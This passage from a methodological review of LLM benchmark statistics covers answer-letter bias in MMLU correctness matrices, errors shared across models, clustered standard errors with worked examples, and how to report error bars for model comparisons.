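Ali also built a correctness matrix with one row for each of 24 models, which answered 500 MMLU questions. Some correlation is inevitable here because strong models get more questions right than weak ones. Ali therefore compared the matrix with simulations in which models differ only in a single skill. In the basic version, the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

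$$P(C_{mi} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's skill, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Other versions allowed for guessing.

The largest eigenvalue reflected skill. The second was 49.9, higher than in 99% of simulations from each suitable version with guessing, so answers to some questions were correlated for a reason other than skill. Those questions could have drawn on the same subject, on which some models did well and others did poorly.

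To test whether the pattern came from gaps in knowledge or a preference for certain letters, Ali asked each question four times, moving the options to different letters. A pattern caused by gaps in knowledge should stay with the question, but this one followed the letter. After a move, a question's place in the pattern had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with the places of other questions whose correct answer had been at the same letter, and only −0.06 to 0.16 with its own place before the move.

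Much of this came from one small model. Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" 81% of the time in the original order, so it appeared able to answer the questions whose answer was A. Removing it lowered the second eigenvalue to 35.0, which a single skill plus guessing could explain. Removing any other single model left the eigenvalue between 47.1 and 52.4. A smaller excess remained without Llama-3.2-1B, and some of that was also linked to answer letters.

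Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. A model that guesses according to a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test. The remaining structure was barely significant, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of near-duplicates. Ali chose several of these analyses after seeing the data, so the details are less certain than the main finding about letters.

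The correct letters were almost evenly distributed, so the dataset contained no cue for the models to learn. The correlation came from one model's existing letter preference. Something similar could happen in NLI if some models answer "neutral" whenever they are unsure. Results on different neutral examples would then be correlated across models, even if the examples shared no cue. Moving options between letters wouldn't remove a preference for the word "neutral", so researchers would have to compare neutral examples with and without a suspected cue.

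### Errors that different models share

Models can also agree on a wrong answer to a single question. Kim and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards. The 60% agreement among 71 models comes from the smaller one. The larger one covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong on a question on this leaderboard, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

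In a third test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with their own. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

In a regression on the larger leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for these similarities.

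Models can share errors without having learned the same dataset cue. One wrong option may be more attractive than the others, or the answer key may be wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the study attributes partly to attractive wrong options. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

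Models' preferences for certain answer letters also make random picking too low a baseline. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter baseline that kept how often each model chose each wrong letter but shuffled those choices among the questions. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with each of three Claude models than this baseline predicted, and the difference was significant for two of them. The baseline does not account for wrong options whose content makes them tempting.

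In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that require rough numerical estimates. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average. The deviations of answers given together were practically uncorrelated (correlations between −0.010 and 0.032), but the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%, because the model kept repeating the same mistake.

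The models' average errors on each question also correlated with one another at 0.60 to 0.69, even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed a common tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. They say similar training text, the way people wrote the questions, and mistakes in the answer key could all produce these correlations. Mistakes in the answer key are probably not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference.

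To link models' shared errors to an annotation artifact, researchers would need to change the cue and see whether the shared wrong answer changes too, because agreement rates alone can't establish the link. The experiments that inserted words like "cats" into SNLI hypotheses did this for single models.

### Error bars for questions that come in groups

Correlated answers also make a test score less precise than the number of questions suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible questions. The standard error then estimates how much the score would vary from one sample to another. For $n$ independently chosen questions with average score $\bar{s}$, it is

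$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. But many tests have several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. If a model understands a passage, it tends to get all the questions about it right. Miller therefore recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for pairs of questions in the same group:

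$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{D}{n^2}}, \qquad D = \sum_{g}\;\sum_{i,j \in g,\; i \neq j} d_i\, d_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the score on question $i$ minus the average score, and $g$ is a cluster of questions. A pair of questions adds to the total if the model gets both right or both wrong, and subtracts from it if the model gets only one right.

Suppose a test has five templates with four examples each, and a model answers every example correctly in three templates and incorrectly in the other two. Its accuracy is 60%, and the ordinary standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/20, or 11.0 percentage points. The clustered standard error also counts how answers within a template vary together, by multiplying the deviations from mean accuracy for each ordered pair of different examples. Each template has 12 such pairs. A pair of right answers contributes 0.4²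 = 0.16 and a pair of wrong answers contributes 0.6² = 0.36, so the sum is 3 × 12 × 0.16 + 2 × 12 × 0.36 = 14.4. Dividing by 20² gives 0.036. The clustered standard error is therefore the square root of 0.012 + 0.036, or 21.9 points, the same as the ordinary standard error for five independent questions at 60% accuracy.

The effect on real tests ranges from slight to large. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests.

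| Test | How the questions are grouped | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | by reading passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | by mathematics problem, in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | by reading passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

On DROP, the clustered standard error is as large as it would be with about a ninth as many independent questions. DROP and RACE-H both group questions by passage, but clustering changes their standard errors by very different factors, so knowing that a test groups its questions isn't enough to predict the size of the correction.

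### Different questions and different training runs

Miller's standard error estimates how much a fixed model's score would vary across new sets of questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the variance across training runs on the same questions. Both calculations include covariance between examples, but neither error bar can replace the other.

HANS has five types of non-entailed example for the lexical overlap rule, and the 100 BERT runs averaged 19%, 41%, 33%, 45% and 1% on them. A run with exactly these accuracies would score 27.8% on the 5,000 examples, with an ordinary standard error of 0.6 points. Treating each type as a cluster raises the standard error to 7.2 points. The actual runs ranged from 5% to 55%, a spread that could not have been calculated from a single run.

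A researcher evaluating a released model needs to consider the choice of questions but not other training runs, while a researcher recommending a training method needs to consider both. Averaging over many runs reduces the uncertainty that comes from the random seed, but not the uncertainty that comes from HANS having only five types of example in this group.

Sampled answers are a third source of uncertainty. Let $x_i$ be a model's average score on question $i$ over many attempts, and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of its score on that question from one attempt to the next. For independently chosen questions, Miller splits the variance of the test score into

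$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Answering every question $K$ times and averaging divides the second term by $K$. If the $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 before dividing by $n$, so repeated answers can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The repeated answers all come from one trained model, so they provide no information about other training runs.

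Miller advises against making a model always choose its most probable answer just to reduce this variance. On a true-or-false test with the same even spread, every $x_i$ would become 0 or 1. The first term would rise from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the sum of both terms before, and repeated answers could no longer reduce the total.

### Few questions and few clusters

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that intervals of this kind are too narrow for small tests. The intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which guarantees an approximately normal distribution for an average only when the sample is large. In simulations with 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

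If a model gets all 20 questions right, the ordinary standard error is zero, which wrongly suggests that the score is certain. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead for independent questions, runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which some groups of questions were harder than others, and found that clustered intervals were also too narrow when there were few questions. A Bayesian method, which estimates the overall accuracy and the differences between groups together, came much closer to the intended 95% coverage. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. In further checks with other assumptions, Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones, and often did better.

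For tests affected by artifacts, the number of clusters is probably a better guide to how precise a score is than the number of examples. HANS has 30,000 examples but only 30 templates, which is a small sample for generalising to new sentence structures.

### Clusters without labels

Calculating a clustered standard error requires knowing which questions belong together. In a reading test, questions about the same passage form a group. Examples that share an annotation artifact may have only one word or a similar length in common, and they are scattered across the dataset without labels. Their groups also overlap, since a short hypothesis containing "not" belongs with both the other short hypotheses and the other negations, whereas Miller's formula puts each question in a single group.

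Researchers can form groups from known cues, such as words with a high $z$ for one label. This links each group to a suspected shortcut but misses cues nobody has thought of. Templates provide ready-made groups for sets like HANS, but not for sentences people wrote freely.

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach, grouping questions by meaning. It represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar prompts close together. The method estimates the number of clusters of similar prompts along with the model's success rate. On four sets of prompts designed to make models misbehave, they conclude that counting every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent prompts by 1.3 to 5.6 times. Part of this estimate may come from their starting assumption of about half as many clusters as prompts,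 although they found that the results held up under other broad assumptions.

Comparing items by meaning is unlikely to reveal most annotation artifacts. "Nobody is eating" and "Nobody has a hat" are about different things, but a model could answer both from the word "nobody". This fits with ANLI, where Ailem and colleagues found no link between similar wording and similar results.

Ailem and colleagues instead grouped examples by which models got them right. When they reweighted the examples using these groups, some models moved up or down by as many as five places across the four tests. With weights drawn at random, the top two models on ANLI swapped places about half the time. But grouping by responses requires results from many models, and it can put examples together because they are equally difficult rather than because they share a common cause. Ali's single-skill simulations are one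 way to check for this.

No grouping of examples is clearly correct, so it is sensible to calculate the standard error with several groupings and report how much it changes. The choice matters little if the standard error stays about the same when examples are grouped by template, by cue and by meaning. If one grouping triples it, the examples in those groups are worth examining, whether or not they turn out to share an artifact.

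### What to report

The appropriate error bar depends on what the researcher is claiming.

| Claim | What varies | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This model does well on questions like these | the questions | number of questions and clusters, how the clusters were formed, clustered or Bayesian interval |
| This training method does well on this test | the training run | number of seeds, spread of scores, independent variance and inter-example covariance |
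| This model answers these particular questions reliably | the sampled answer and the prompt | answers per question, how seeds were assigned, results with different prompts |

The unit of counting also needs to be clear. In a safety test that Kaur uses as an example, Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Without the number of such responses among all 1,640, readers can't calculate how often a single response is harmful. Kaur recommends reporting the unit, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation within each group.

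When comparing two models on the same questions, researchers should calculate the standard error from the difference on each question. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, Miller's formula is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between them is half what it would be if the models had answered separate sets of questions. Shared errors therefore make a comparison between two models more precise, although they make a majority vote less useful. If the questions come in groups, the standard error of the difference also needs the clustered correction.

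These calculations need results for individual questions, which many published comparisons leave out. In *evalci*, a software library for error bars on language model tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Because only total scores were available, Chandrahas had to treat the questions as independent and the models as if they had taken separate tests.

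The most useful thing a study of artifacts can publish is the complete correctness matrix, with the seed and prompt for each row and any known template or cue for each column. Other researchers could then test new groupings without training or prompting the models again.
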